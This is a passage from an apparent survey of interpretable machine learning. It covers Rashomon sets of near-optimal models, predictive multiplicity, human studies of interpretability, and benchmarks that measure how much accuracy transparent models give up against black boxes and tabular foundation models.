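With ρ = 0.2, an error of 10% becomes 26% and an error of 13% becomes 27.8%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 3 to 1.8 percentage points, so with ε = 0.02 the worse model now enters the set. In tests on 12 datasets with up to 25% added noise, the number of near-optimal trees rose on average.

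*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that analysts have to simplify in this way even if a complex process generated the data, because a complex model would fit the noise. I find this a convincing reason to try simple models on noisy data. It is weaker evidence that a readable model will be good enough, since cross-validation might select trees with hundreds of leaves. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger sets of near-optimal models is mostly experimental.

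### Rashomon sets and posteriors

A Bayesian posterior also describes many models at once, but it gives each a weight, whereas the Rashomon set has a hard cut-off. The two agree on which models are best if the posterior has the form

P(T | D) = e^(−cL(T)) / Z

where c and Z are constants. If T* is the best model, then

L(T) ≤ L* + ε exactly when P(T | D) ≥ e^(−cε) × P(T* | D)

The Rashomon set then contains every model that is at least e^(−cε) times as probable as the MAP model.

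We get this form if each of the N labels differs from the tree's prediction with the same probability q. Then c = N log((1 − q)/q), and the matching prior is proportional to e^(−cλ × leaves). For the bank, with N = 100 and q = 0.1, each extra error divides a tree's probability by nine. A tolerance of 0.02 corresponds to two errors, so the set contains every tree at least 1/81 as probable as the best. Each of the three one-split trees has a posterior probability of almost a third.

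The match depends on that prior, whose penalty per leaf grows with the number of cases. In MAPTree's prior, the penalty for a split depends on its depth and does not grow with the number of cases. MAPTree can therefore rank trees differently, and there may be no cut-off that makes the two collections equal. To keep the same cut-off in the posterior, ε also has to shrink in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows. With 1,000 borrowers, ε = 0.02 corresponds to 20 errors, and the set would include trees 10¹⁹ times less probable than the best.

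A cut-off can also miss most of the probability. Suppose there is one best tree and a million others that are each 1,000 times less probable. A cut-off of 1/81 keeps only the best tree, which has 0.1% of the posterior. An average over models therefore needs the weights, though they matter less for checking whether any good model has a certain property.

The two approaches also differ in how they find models. Xin and colleagues ran a BART sampler restricted to one tree on the Monk 2 data. In 46 seconds it found 488 distinct trees, while TreeFARMS found 10⁸. The comparison is a little unfair because the sampler targets a posterior with a different prior and can estimate an average without finding every tree. But samplers for trees can get stuck, which a complete list avoids. With the list, we can weight each tree by e^(−cL(T)) and get exact posterior probabilities within the set. Sampling remains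 the practical choice for models too large to enumerate.

### What people can do with the set

A single model can mislead about which inputs matter. If the bank sees only the tree that splits on income, income looks essential and the other inputs look useless. Shuffling the income column raises that tree's error from 10% to about 50%, but does not change the error of the other two trees. Across the whole set, the importance of each input ranges from 0 to about 40 percentage points, so none of them is indispensable.

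Xin and colleagues computed such ranges exactly for trees that predict whether people will accept a coupon for a bar. Two inputs that record how often someone goes to bars were the most important in all the good trees, which is a stronger finding than if they had been the most important in only one tree.

The full set isn't always necessary. Arslan and colleagues compared importance scores from the best 100 trees with those from the best 10,000. The five most important inputs agreed closely on 26 of 29 datasets, compared with 19 for the best tree alone. The full rankings agreed well on only 17 datasets.

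The set can also show how much a result depends on a few cases. Xin and colleagues proved that if someone removes K of the N cases, the new best tree is still in the original set as long as ε is at least 2K/N. With ε = 0.02, the bank can remove any one of its 100 borrowers and find the new best tree among the three it already has.

Experts can use the set to apply requirements they left out of the objective. A lender who doesn't want to judge people by income can choose one of the other two trees without losing any training accuracy. Liu and Lodi scored 1,000 near-optimal models of the DOROTHEA drug data by AUC without running the solver again. Arslan and colleagues searched a dataset's ten million most accurate trees for fair ones, measuring fairness by the difference in true positive rates between two groups.

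With ten million candidates, some will look fair by chance, so the chosen tree needs to be checked on new data. If the requirement is clear from the start, building it into the search is simpler. The set is most useful when experts recognise a problem only once they see a model.

### Equally good models, different decisions

Each of the bank's three trees makes 10 errors, but for 30 of the 100 borrowers the prediction depends on which tree the bank uses. For an applicant with a new job, a good income and no missed payments, one tree predicts default and the other two predict repayment. An applicant who is refused can read the tree the bank used and still object that an equally accurate tree predicts repayment. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun called this problem predictive multiplicity in 2020.

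In their paper on noise, Semenova and colleagues measure it by pattern diversity. This is the average share of cases on which two randomly chosen sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree, where the same set may be chosen twice. For the bank it is 13%. They proved that if the best model has a training error of e, and the set is defined by error alone, pattern diversity is at most

2(e + ε)(1 − e − ε) + 2ε

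With ε = 0.01, the limit on diversity is 6% when the best error is 1% and 45% when it is 30%. In the experiments, diversity rose with added noise on most datasets. The noise that helps make simple models competitive therefore also leaves more room for arbitrary decisions.

One reply is that the problem exists whether or not anyone computes the set. Retraining a black-box model from a different random starting point can also change individual decisions, and usually nobody checks which applicants are affected. Another reply is that the bank can choose its tree for a stated reason, such as a smaller difference between groups. That makes the choice less arbitrary, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the other trees would have accepted.

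The bank could also combine the trees by majority vote. A vote of the three trees makes no errors on these data, and the six-leaf tree makes the same predictions. But nobody could follow a vote of thousands of trees.

In my view, the most convincing response is to use one readable tree and send the disputed cases to a person, since disagreement among the models is a sign that the data do not settle the case. The number of such cases depends on the tolerance ε. Raising ε enlarges the set of models, which can only add disputed cases, and the data alone do not determine the right value.

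## Size as a measure of interpretability, and tests with people

The searches in the earlier sections need a numerical measure of complexity, so they count the leaves in a tree, the rules in a list or the non-zero coefficients in a linear model. These counts are quick to compute and easy to bound, which helps make the searches fast. Only tests with people can show whether a lower count makes a model easier to understand.

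### What a count leaves out

A count of a model's parts measures how much there is to read in total, not how much a reader needs to follow one prediction. A balanced tree with eight leaves applies three tests to every case. A comb-shaped tree with eight leaves can apply up to seven, but if half of the remaining cases reach a leaf at each test, the average is about two. A count also weights all inputs equally, so a tree that tests age and weight scores the same as one that tests two liver enzymes.

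Leaves and curves can't be converted into a common unit of size, because which model is easier to read depends on the task. Predicting one case is easier with the balanced tree, where the reader answers three questions, than with an additive model of eight curves, where the reader looks up eight heights and adds them. Finding out how age affects the risk is easier with the additive model, because the reader only has to look at one curve. In the tree, age may appear in several places, and its effect in each depends on the earlier answers. Counting stored numbers doesn't help either, because people see a curve with 256 heights as a single shape.

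Researchers can compare kinds of model by giving people the same task with each. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2019), 1,000 people worked out a model's output for one input and then for a slightly different one. They did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks, but this result holds only for the model sizes tested. *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2018) fits a regression that predicts people's ratings from three structural features. The formula puts different kinds of model on one scale, but its weights could differ for other readers or tasks.

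### Trees with three to eleven leaves

Babbar and colleagues use the number of leaves as their main measure of interpretability, and cite two studies in support. In one, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 people about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish. Fifty-two of the participants answered all 98 questions. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. People's average rating of how hard each tree was to understand correlated at 0.97 with its number of leaves, 0.57 with its depth and 0.17 with the number of branches per split.

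This is good evidence for using the number of leaves to measure how hard a small tree is as a whole. For specific tasks, the depth of the leaf that people needed mattered more than the total number of leaves. When people classified an animal, a deeper leaf significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons and the rated difficulty in 16.

Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10 by an average of 1.92, a drawn tree easier than the same tree in plain text by 2.31, and meaningful names easier than meaningless ones by 1.54. The usual objective doesn't account for whether the tree is drawn or the names are meaningful.

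Babbar and colleagues report that the other study, by Zhou and colleagues, also found that fewer leaves were better, and that deep trees were easier than shallow ones with the same number of leaves. Piltaver and colleagues compared two nine-leaf trees of different depths and found almost no difference. A depth limit, which many exact searches impose, is therefore easier to justify as a way to save computation than as a help to readers.

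Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to large trees. Even among trees that people can read, smaller is not always better. A 1999 study describes doctors who preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

### Do visible coefficients help people decide?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

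In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw two coefficients guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none. A model with eight coefficients would count as very sparse in most of the searches described earlier, and is within Miller's range of seven plus or minus two.

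For ordinary apartments, people followed the predictions of a visible two-input model no more closely than those of a hidden eight-input one. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions unchanged. They reported more confidence in the visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

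The researchers also tested whether people could correct a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices closer to the American median | Worse |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated the price before they saw the model | No significant difference |
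| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a sentence pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms removed the difference. Their participants were not property experts, and all the experiments used similar linear models, so doctors with a rule list might behave differently.

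The researchers had designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Transparency therefore helped people who examined the model in advance but hindered those who used it one case at a time.

### Topics that predict well but read badly

People interpret a topic in a topic model by reading a list of its most probable words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether these lists make sense. They mixed a topic's five most probable words with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people easily pick "apple" out of dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but they can only guess if the real words have nothing obvious in common. When one topic's words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican"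 and "taxis", seven out of eight people wrongly chose "taxis" as the intruder.

Chang and colleagues trained three kinds of topic model on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. These included latent Dirichlet allocation and the correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to occur together. The correlated model was generally the best at predicting unseen documents. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five it gave the best ranking to the words that actually occurred. But its topics did worst when people evaluated them. Across all the models, those with higher likelihood tended to have less coherent topics.

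The test may be a little unfair to the correlated model, because an intruder from a closely related topic is harder to spot. In a second test, people read the start of a document and chose which of four topics did not belong to it. The other two kinds of model generally did better than the correlated model on this test too.

### Measuring interpretability on people during the search

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, put people inside the optimisation. They look for a MAP model, as in the Bayesian methods described earlier, but the prior depends on how quickly people can work out a model's predictions. Every value of this prior requires a user study, so the method tries to run as few as possible:

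1. Train many different models and keep those above an accuracy threshold. This step needs no people.
2. Test one model on people and record their average response time.
3. Use a Gaussian process to predict the response time for every untested model, with a standard deviation. It assumes that models that rely on similar inputs take similar times.
4. Test the model with the lowest value of predicted time minus one standard deviation, then return to step 3.

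Suppose the predictions are 12 seconds for tree A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 14 seconds for tree B, with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the standard deviation from each prediction gives 11 and 9, so people test tree B next. Its predicted time is longer, but its larger standard deviation gives it a better chance of being much faster.

Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees on each of two datasets and ran ten rounds of tests with machine learning researchers. Response times fell over the rounds, by more than practice alone would explain. The size measures that went with fast answers differed:

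| Task | What the method converged on |
|---|---|
| Is a mushroom edible or poisonous? | Fewest nodes and shortest paths |
| Does a person earn over $50,000 a year? | Fewest different inputs |

Each dataset had only one run, so the results are limited evidence about mushrooms or incomes, but they do suggest that no single count suits every dataset. Lage and colleagues also found in simulations that an optimiser using the wrong count can rank the best model far down the list. Estimating the right measure from a few cases often worked better than computing the wrong one exactly.

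The method needs patient participants. In a pilot study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, response times varied too much between people for the optimisation to be worthwhile. The first step would be easier today because programs such as PRAXIS can supply large sets of near-optimal trees.

### A linear model in small steps

Another way to improve on counting is to ask how well someone could explain the model. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, build a linear model up from zero by changing one coefficient at a time. Their example predicts a child's age from height and weight, in standardised units:

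age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The minus sign is confusing, because heavier children are usually older. It makes sense only after the model has taken account of height. With both coefficients at zero, the mean squared error is 2.04. Three ways to reach the final model are:

| Updates, in order | Error after each update | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Height to 2.12, weight to −0.94 | 1.13, 0.25 | 1.38 |
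| Weight to −0.94, height to 2.12 | 4.74, 0.25 | 4.99 |
| Height to 1.70, weight to −0.94, height to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 | 1.28 |

The second sequence is a bad explanation because its first step gives a model that is worse than having no model. To compare sequences, Bertsimas and colleagues multiply the error after step k by γᵏ and add the results. With γ = 1, the three-step sequence has the lowest total. With γ = 2, the totals are 3.26, 10.48 and 4.92, so the first sequence has the lowest. A large γ favours short sequences, and a small one favours accurate early steps.

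The shortest sequence leading to a model has one step for each non-zero coefficient, so ordinary sparsity is a special case. The measure can also change which model people choose. Two greedy steps give errors of 0.42 and 0.39. The first error is much lower than in any of the sequences above, but the final model is less accurate. Finding the best sequence is a hard optimisation problem, and the formula alone can't show whether readers find the result easier to follow.

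### Inputs that people understand

A sparse model is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its inputs mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, one on phone customers who leave and one on smoking. For each dataset, they took the ten most informative inputs and kept the five with the best ratings. Using these instead of the five most informative inputs reduced a decision tree's balanced accuracy from 74.6% to 73.1% on the customer data and from 76.1% to 75.6% on the smoking data.

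Some ratings were surprising. People rated hearing in the left ear as the hardest input in the smoking data, probably because they did not know how to read the measurements. A clearer label might help more than removing such an input.

A follow-up by the same group, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), tested the idea on readers. It used random forests and a post hoc method that produced written explanations from the five chosen inputs. Accuracy hardly changed. When 60 people compared pairs of explanations, the estimated chance of preferring the one whose inputs were more understandable was 64.5% for the customers and 71.5% for the smokers. But when 59 others rated explanations one at a time, the differences were about 1.0 and 0.1 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and neither was significant. People chose the explanation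 they felt they understood better, which is weaker evidence than a test of what they had understood.

An exact search could use the same ratings directly. Its objective could penalise non-zero coefficients more heavily for inputs that people find obscure, instead of penalising them all equally. Branch and bound would work in much the same way.

### A thousand readable parts

All these measures concern models that a person could read in full. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) remarks that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. The same applies to additive models. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456 terms, so a reader who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 12 hours and would have forgotten most of them by the end.

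Software can make a single prediction readable by showing only the path to one leaf or, as with the readmission model, the terms that matter most for one patient. Results on small trees, with at most 11 leaves, suggest why this helps, since people's effort depended more on the depth of the relevant leaf than on the size of the tree. Questions about the whole tree were harder. People classified animals correctly 98% of the time, but only 73% of their answers were right when they had to find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that can't fly.

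A program can also search a large model to answer precise questions. For example, it can list every illness that lowers the predicted risk of death, which would have turned up the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The answer is exact because the program reads the model's own parts. But someone has to think of the question, and nobody had a reason to search for the gap in the recorded heart rates, which Caruana and colleagues found only by looking at the curve.

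A short tree can summarise a large model by imitating it, but like other post hoc explanations, it may be wrong about the cases that matter. An exact summary, such as the average effect of each input, avoids that risk but hides the cases that differ from the average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could warn people about unusual cases and hide the model's details until someone asks for them. Their fourth experiment shows that such a warning can work, but the researchers already knew which apartments the model would get wrong.

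## How much accuracy transparency costs

An interpretable model may predict less accurately than a black box. Several studies found little or no difference on tables with meaningful columns, but the best-known additive models score a few percentage points lower than the stronger black boxes that have appeared since.

### What a constraint does to training and test error

Let F be all the models that a flexible method could produce, and G the readable models among them. Because every model in G is also in F,

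lowest training error in G ≥ lowest training error in F

A constraint can therefore never improve the best possible fit to the training data. It can still reduce the error on new data, because a small class of models has less room to fit noise. For yes-or-no predictions and n independent training examples, a standard bound holds for every model in a finite class at once, with a probability of at least 95%:

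error on new data ≤ training error + √(log(20 × number of models) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples and complete trees over 20 yes-or-no inputs, the last term of the bound is 8.6 percentage points for trees with two levels, 12.0 for three and 16.9 for four. By this bound, a fourth level is worth adding only if it reduces training error by at least 4.9 points. Real gaps between training and test error are usually much smaller than the bound allows, but they also tend to grow with the number of possible models.

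The last term shrinks as the data grow. With 100,000 examples it is ten times smaller, so a small class gives much less extra protection than it did, but the readable models still can't express any more patterns. Transparency should therefore reduce accuracy least when data are scarce and noisy, and most when data are plentiful and the true pattern is complicated. The survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) lists similar conditions under which complex models are more accurate: a complex true function, data spread widely over the possible values, and enough data to fit a complex model.

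Part of the cost can come from the algorithm. Write f* for the best model in F, g* for the best readable model, ĝ for the readable model that an algorithm returns, and L for the training error. Then

L(ĝ) − L(f*) = class cost + search cost

class cost = L(g*) − L(f*)

search cost = L(ĝ) − L(g*)

The exclusive-or data from the section on trees show the difference between the two kinds of loss. Greedy training gave a two-level tree with 40 errors in 100 cases, although another two-level tree makes none, so the whole loss comes from the search. An additive model without pairs makes at least 25 errors on the same data, even with the best fit, because no sum of separate effects can get all four combinations of x₁ and x₂ right. That loss comes entirely from the model class, and adding a single heat map for x₁ and x₂ together removes it.

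A benchmark that reports only the final accuracy doesn't separate the accuracy lost by requiring an interpretable model from the accuracy lost when the search misses the best one. Exact search removes the second loss on the training data, but it takes more computing time.

### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin argues that when the data are structured, with meaningful inputs and careful preprocessing, complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. In applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box.

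One target of the argument is a widely copied chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises. The chart has no units and is not based on data. *The quest for interpretable and responsible artificial intelligence* (Belle, 2019) also describes it as notional and adds that interpretable methods seem to be catching up where black boxes had been ahead. Rudin objects that a version based on real data would depend on the algorithms compared. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 would mostly show how much algorithms had improved.

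The chart also assumes a fixed dataset, whereas analysts usually clean and rebuild their data after seeing the first results. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models led the team to correct errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. These corrections improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

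Another example is a list of three rules that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

On these data, the list has similar rates of true and false positives to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

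This comparison is limited evidence because COMPAS is a weak baseline, designed by experts by hand rather than produced by a standard learning algorithm. Rudin's stronger evidence is that black-box learning methods also predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on chance, so every method may be close to the same limit on accuracy.

### Are the examples too easy?

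Some AI safety researchers accept the argument for such tables but doubt that it applies more widely. Rudin's examples mostly have few inputs, each with a clear meaning, while models for photographs or speech don't have inputs like these.

A speech experiment supports the doubt. The task was to detect stop phonemes, sounds such as "p" and "t", in a recording, which is far easier than transcribing speech. A neural network reached an AUC of about 0.95, and a decision tree about 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, so the tree kept only a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing. Part of the gap could be because the search missed the best tree, but a better search is unlikely to close a 20-point gap when single acoustic measurements mean so little on their own.

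The two sides disagree less than the word "myth" suggests. Rudin claims equal performance mainly for structured data, where the sceptics agree that people should use interpretable models. The dispute is over how far the claim extends. Even Rudin and colleagues find it almost magical that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. One possible reason is that when data are noisy, many models perform almost equally well (see the section on near-optimal models).

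*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) notes that interpretability is hard to define and even harder to quantify. The accuracy lost to transparency therefore always depends on the particular constraint placed on the model. An additive model with hundreds of heat maps loses less accuracy than a five-point score, but is much harder to understand.

### Benchmarks against standard black boxes

As mentioned earlier, Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off when they compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned every model and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model on each dataset. This is good evidence that people don't need a black box to get high accuracy. It doesn't show that the two groups were equally accurate on every dataset, or that models much smaller than an additive model can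 be as accurate.

Krishnamoorthy tested a more compact model, a sparse logistic regression on short patterns and pairs of inputs, using 24 real datasets and 16 simulated ones with built-in interactions. Its average AUC was within 1.4 points of that of tuned boosted trees, and it had roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts. EBMs, the additive models built from tiny trees, were slightly more accurate than the compact model but needed much larger tables of numbers.

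Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable methods, testing nine regression methods and seven classification methods on 216 real datasets. They limited ordinary trees to six levels because deeper trees can have hundreds of nodes or more.

On the 137 regression datasets, EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a neural additive model called IGANN, and polynomial regression with an L1 penalty. Trees, nearest neighbours and plain linear models ranked lowest. The difference in scores between EBMs and symbolic regression was not significant. The order stayed much the same when Billa and colleagues tested the models on outcomes outside the training range.

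The 79 classification datasets showed no such ranking. EBMs were slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was behind, but the others overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to predict which method would win from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how close to linear it was. This worked for regression but almost never for classification, so someone with a classification problem has to try several interpretable methods.

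The study has no black-box baseline, so it can't measure the trade-off between black-box and interpretable models. It does show a smaller trade-off among interpretable models, where polynomial regression was more accurate than the lasso but had far more terms, including products and powers that are harder to read.

The symbolic regression results also fit the theory. The method's relative performance fell as the datasets grew, and longer training did not help. Billa and colleagues found that the formulas stayed very short even with many cases, and they suspect that the rule for selecting a formula penalised length too heavily. Favouring short formulas was useful on small datasets but apparently limited accuracy on large ones.

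### Tabular foundation models

The black boxes in these comparisons learn each dataset from scratch. Tabular foundation models, such as the TabICLv2 network described earlier, need no training on a new table because their developers have already trained them on a huge number of others, mostly simulated. The best-known family is TabPFN. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference.

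*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) notes that researchers still understand very little about how these networks represent a table or compute a prediction.

The main public ranking is *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They removed duplicates, tables made from images, and data without a real prediction task, among other things. The remaining datasets have between 500 and 250,000 training rows.

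TabArena rates models by Elo, the system used in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of predicting better on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 rating points means winning about ten times out of eleven. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full board in a report dated 31 October 2026. It has 99 entries, many of them versions of the same model with different amounts of tuning. The best EBM entry is 58th. In the table below, every model except Kumo-Tabular is the version that combines several tuned settings:

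| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, first overall) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

By these ratings, LightGBM would beat an EBM on 66% of classification datasets and 89% of regression datasets. Kumo-Tabular would beat it on 98% of all datasets. EBMs are still ahead of random forests overall, and of XGBoost and LightGBM with default settings. Among the interpretable methods that Billa and colleagues tested, EBMs came first in regression, but that is also where they are furthest behind black boxes.

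Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. The leaderboard also reports improvability, which is the percentage by which the best entry's error on each dataset is lower than the model's, averaged over the datasets. For classification it is 22% for the EBM, 19% for LightGBM and 6% for Kumo-Tabular. TabArena's error for yes-or-no outcomes is one minus the AUC, so if an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, cutting its error by 22% would raise the AUC to about 0.92. The gap between EBMs and boosted trees is therefore small in classification, even though boosted trees usually win.

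Eisenberg and colleagues report ordinary accuracy for the same kinds of model, on four collections of classification datasets:

| Collection | Datasets | EBM | CatBoost (boosted trees) | TabICLv2 (foundation model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

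EBMs roughly tied with CatBoost on two of the four collections and trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On 119 regression datasets, the EBM's typical error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's.

These gaps could be larger or smaller than those between the models available today. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, which may have widened the gaps, because foundation models have tended to do best on small data. But stronger models than TabICLv2 now exist, so the gaps could also be too small. TabICLv2 is no longer near the top, and its rating on the October board is almost 400 points below Kumo-Tabular's.

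The finding of "no strict trade-off" therefore holds only in part. For classification, additive models are still nearly as accurate as boosted trees, the kind of rival most earlier studies considered, but for regression they are clearly behind. The best foundation models beat them on nearly every dataset in TabArena, usually by a modest amount. Smaller models such as point scores and short trees are not on the leaderboard, and nothing suggests that they would do better than EBMs on average.

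Interpretable models may narrow the accuracy gap with black-box models by using them for part of the task. TICL³, which uses TabICLv2 to choose similar cases, scored 0.3 to 1.6 points below TabICLv2 on the four collections.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposed forbidding black boxes whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers of foundation models could now often show a real difference in accuracy, so the ban would not apply. Rudin's weaker proposal would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would still be useful because buyers could see whether the difference was half a point or five points.

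### Computing time

Billa and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". In their tests, GOSDT took about 100 times as long as a greedy tree, and IGANN took even longer. EBMs and the other flexible methods took 10 to 100 times as long as the simplest methods.

Longer training times matter more when a model has to be retrained often. Billa and colleagues allowed up to 50 tuning trials on each of four splits of the data, or up to 200 runs. If a greedy tree takes one second per run, 200 runs take just over three minutes. A method that takes 100 seconds per run would need about five and a half hours. That is acceptable for a hospital score that stays in use for years, but impractical for a model that a shop retrains every hour.

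Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than the computing and analysts' time needed to build an interpretable one. Some exact searches are also quick; CORELS, for example, found its three rules and proved them optimal in under a minute. Staff may be the larger expense, because someone has to choose sensible constraints and build meaningful inputs, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this.

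A foundation model can now make predictions for a new dataset faster than a search can find an optimal tree, which reverses the usual comparison. Cheng and colleagues trained TabAbax for between 2,700 and 3,500 GPU-hours, but this training doesn't have to be repeated for new tables. On the CC-18 datasets, TabICLv2 took about one second to prepare a table and five seconds to predict the test cases. Searching for an optimal tree can take hours and has to be repeated for every new dataset.

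This speed also helps someone who plans to deploy an interpretable model. Rudin recommends using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible, and a foundation model now does this in seconds. If an interpretable model comes within half a point of that level, there is little reason to look further. If it is five points behind, the analyst can test whether a certified search or an extra heat map closes the gap, to learn whether the loss came from the search or from the model class.

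### Images and text

No image model that people can follow from the pixels to the answer comes close to the accuracy of an ordinary deep network. Rudin argues that some forms of interpretability can be added to vision models without losing accuracy, but the evidence is for models that are only partly transparent. For example, a network can recognise a bird by comparing patches of the new photo with patches of training photos and adding up the similarities. People can see which patches matched, but a deep network still computes how similar they are. Concept bottlenecks are also only partly transparent, and they can lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

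High test accuracy on images can also be misleading. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some images and showed what kind of machine had taken them. Such a model can do well on a test set from the same hospitals and much worse when a hospital buys new equipment. Some of the accuracy that a more transparent model would give up may therefore depend on cues like this, and would be lost anyway when the equipment changed.

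For text, the accuracy lost to transparency depends on the task. A linear model that counts words can sort documents into topics quite well. No readable model can write or answer questions at a useful level, so for those tasks the choice is between more and less opaque models. The losses described earlier, for a concept layer and for sparse weights, come from making part of a network or a very small network readable. No fully readable language model exists, so nobody has measured how much less accurate it would be.

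### What one percentage point means in use

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two models that predict which patients it can safely send home. One is a black box that uses 130 inputs and is right for 90% of test patients. The other is a point score that uses five inputs and is right for 89%. Over 10,000 patients, the black box would make 1,000 mistakes and the point score would make 1,100.

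The hospital should first check whether the accuracy gap could be due to chance. If the test set has 1,000 patients and the two models disagree on a tenth of them, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about two percentage points either way, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 test patients, the margin is about 0.6 points.

Suppose that the gap is real. The test data were clean, but in use staff type in the values and get 1% of them wrong. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS, where such a rate would put at least one error in more than half of all questionnaires. With exactly 130 entries the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With five entries it is 5%. A single wrong entry matters more in the short score, so assume that it spoils the prediction for one affected patient in 10, compared with one in 50 for the black box:

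| | Black box | Point score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes with clean data | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Patients with at least one typing error | 7,292 | 490 |
| Extra mistakes | 146 | 49 |
| Total | 1,146 | 1,149 |

The advantage has disappeared, even without counting the benefit of being able to read the model. A nurse who can see all five values on one card might also notice that a patient's age was entered as 73 instead of 37. The result depends on the assumed error rates, and a hospital that fills in the inputs automatically from its records might have far fewer such errors.

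Doctors can also overrule a prediction. Each correct change removes one mistake and each wrong change adds one. If doctors change m predictions and are right in a share a of them, the number of mistakes falls by

m × (2a − 1)

To make up for 100 extra mistakes by the score, doctors need to change 125 of its predictions if their changes are right 90% of the time, or 500 if they are right 60% of the time. At 50%, their changes do not reduce mistakes on average. Doctors can also overrule a black box, so only the improvement that comes from being able to read the model counts in the score's favour.

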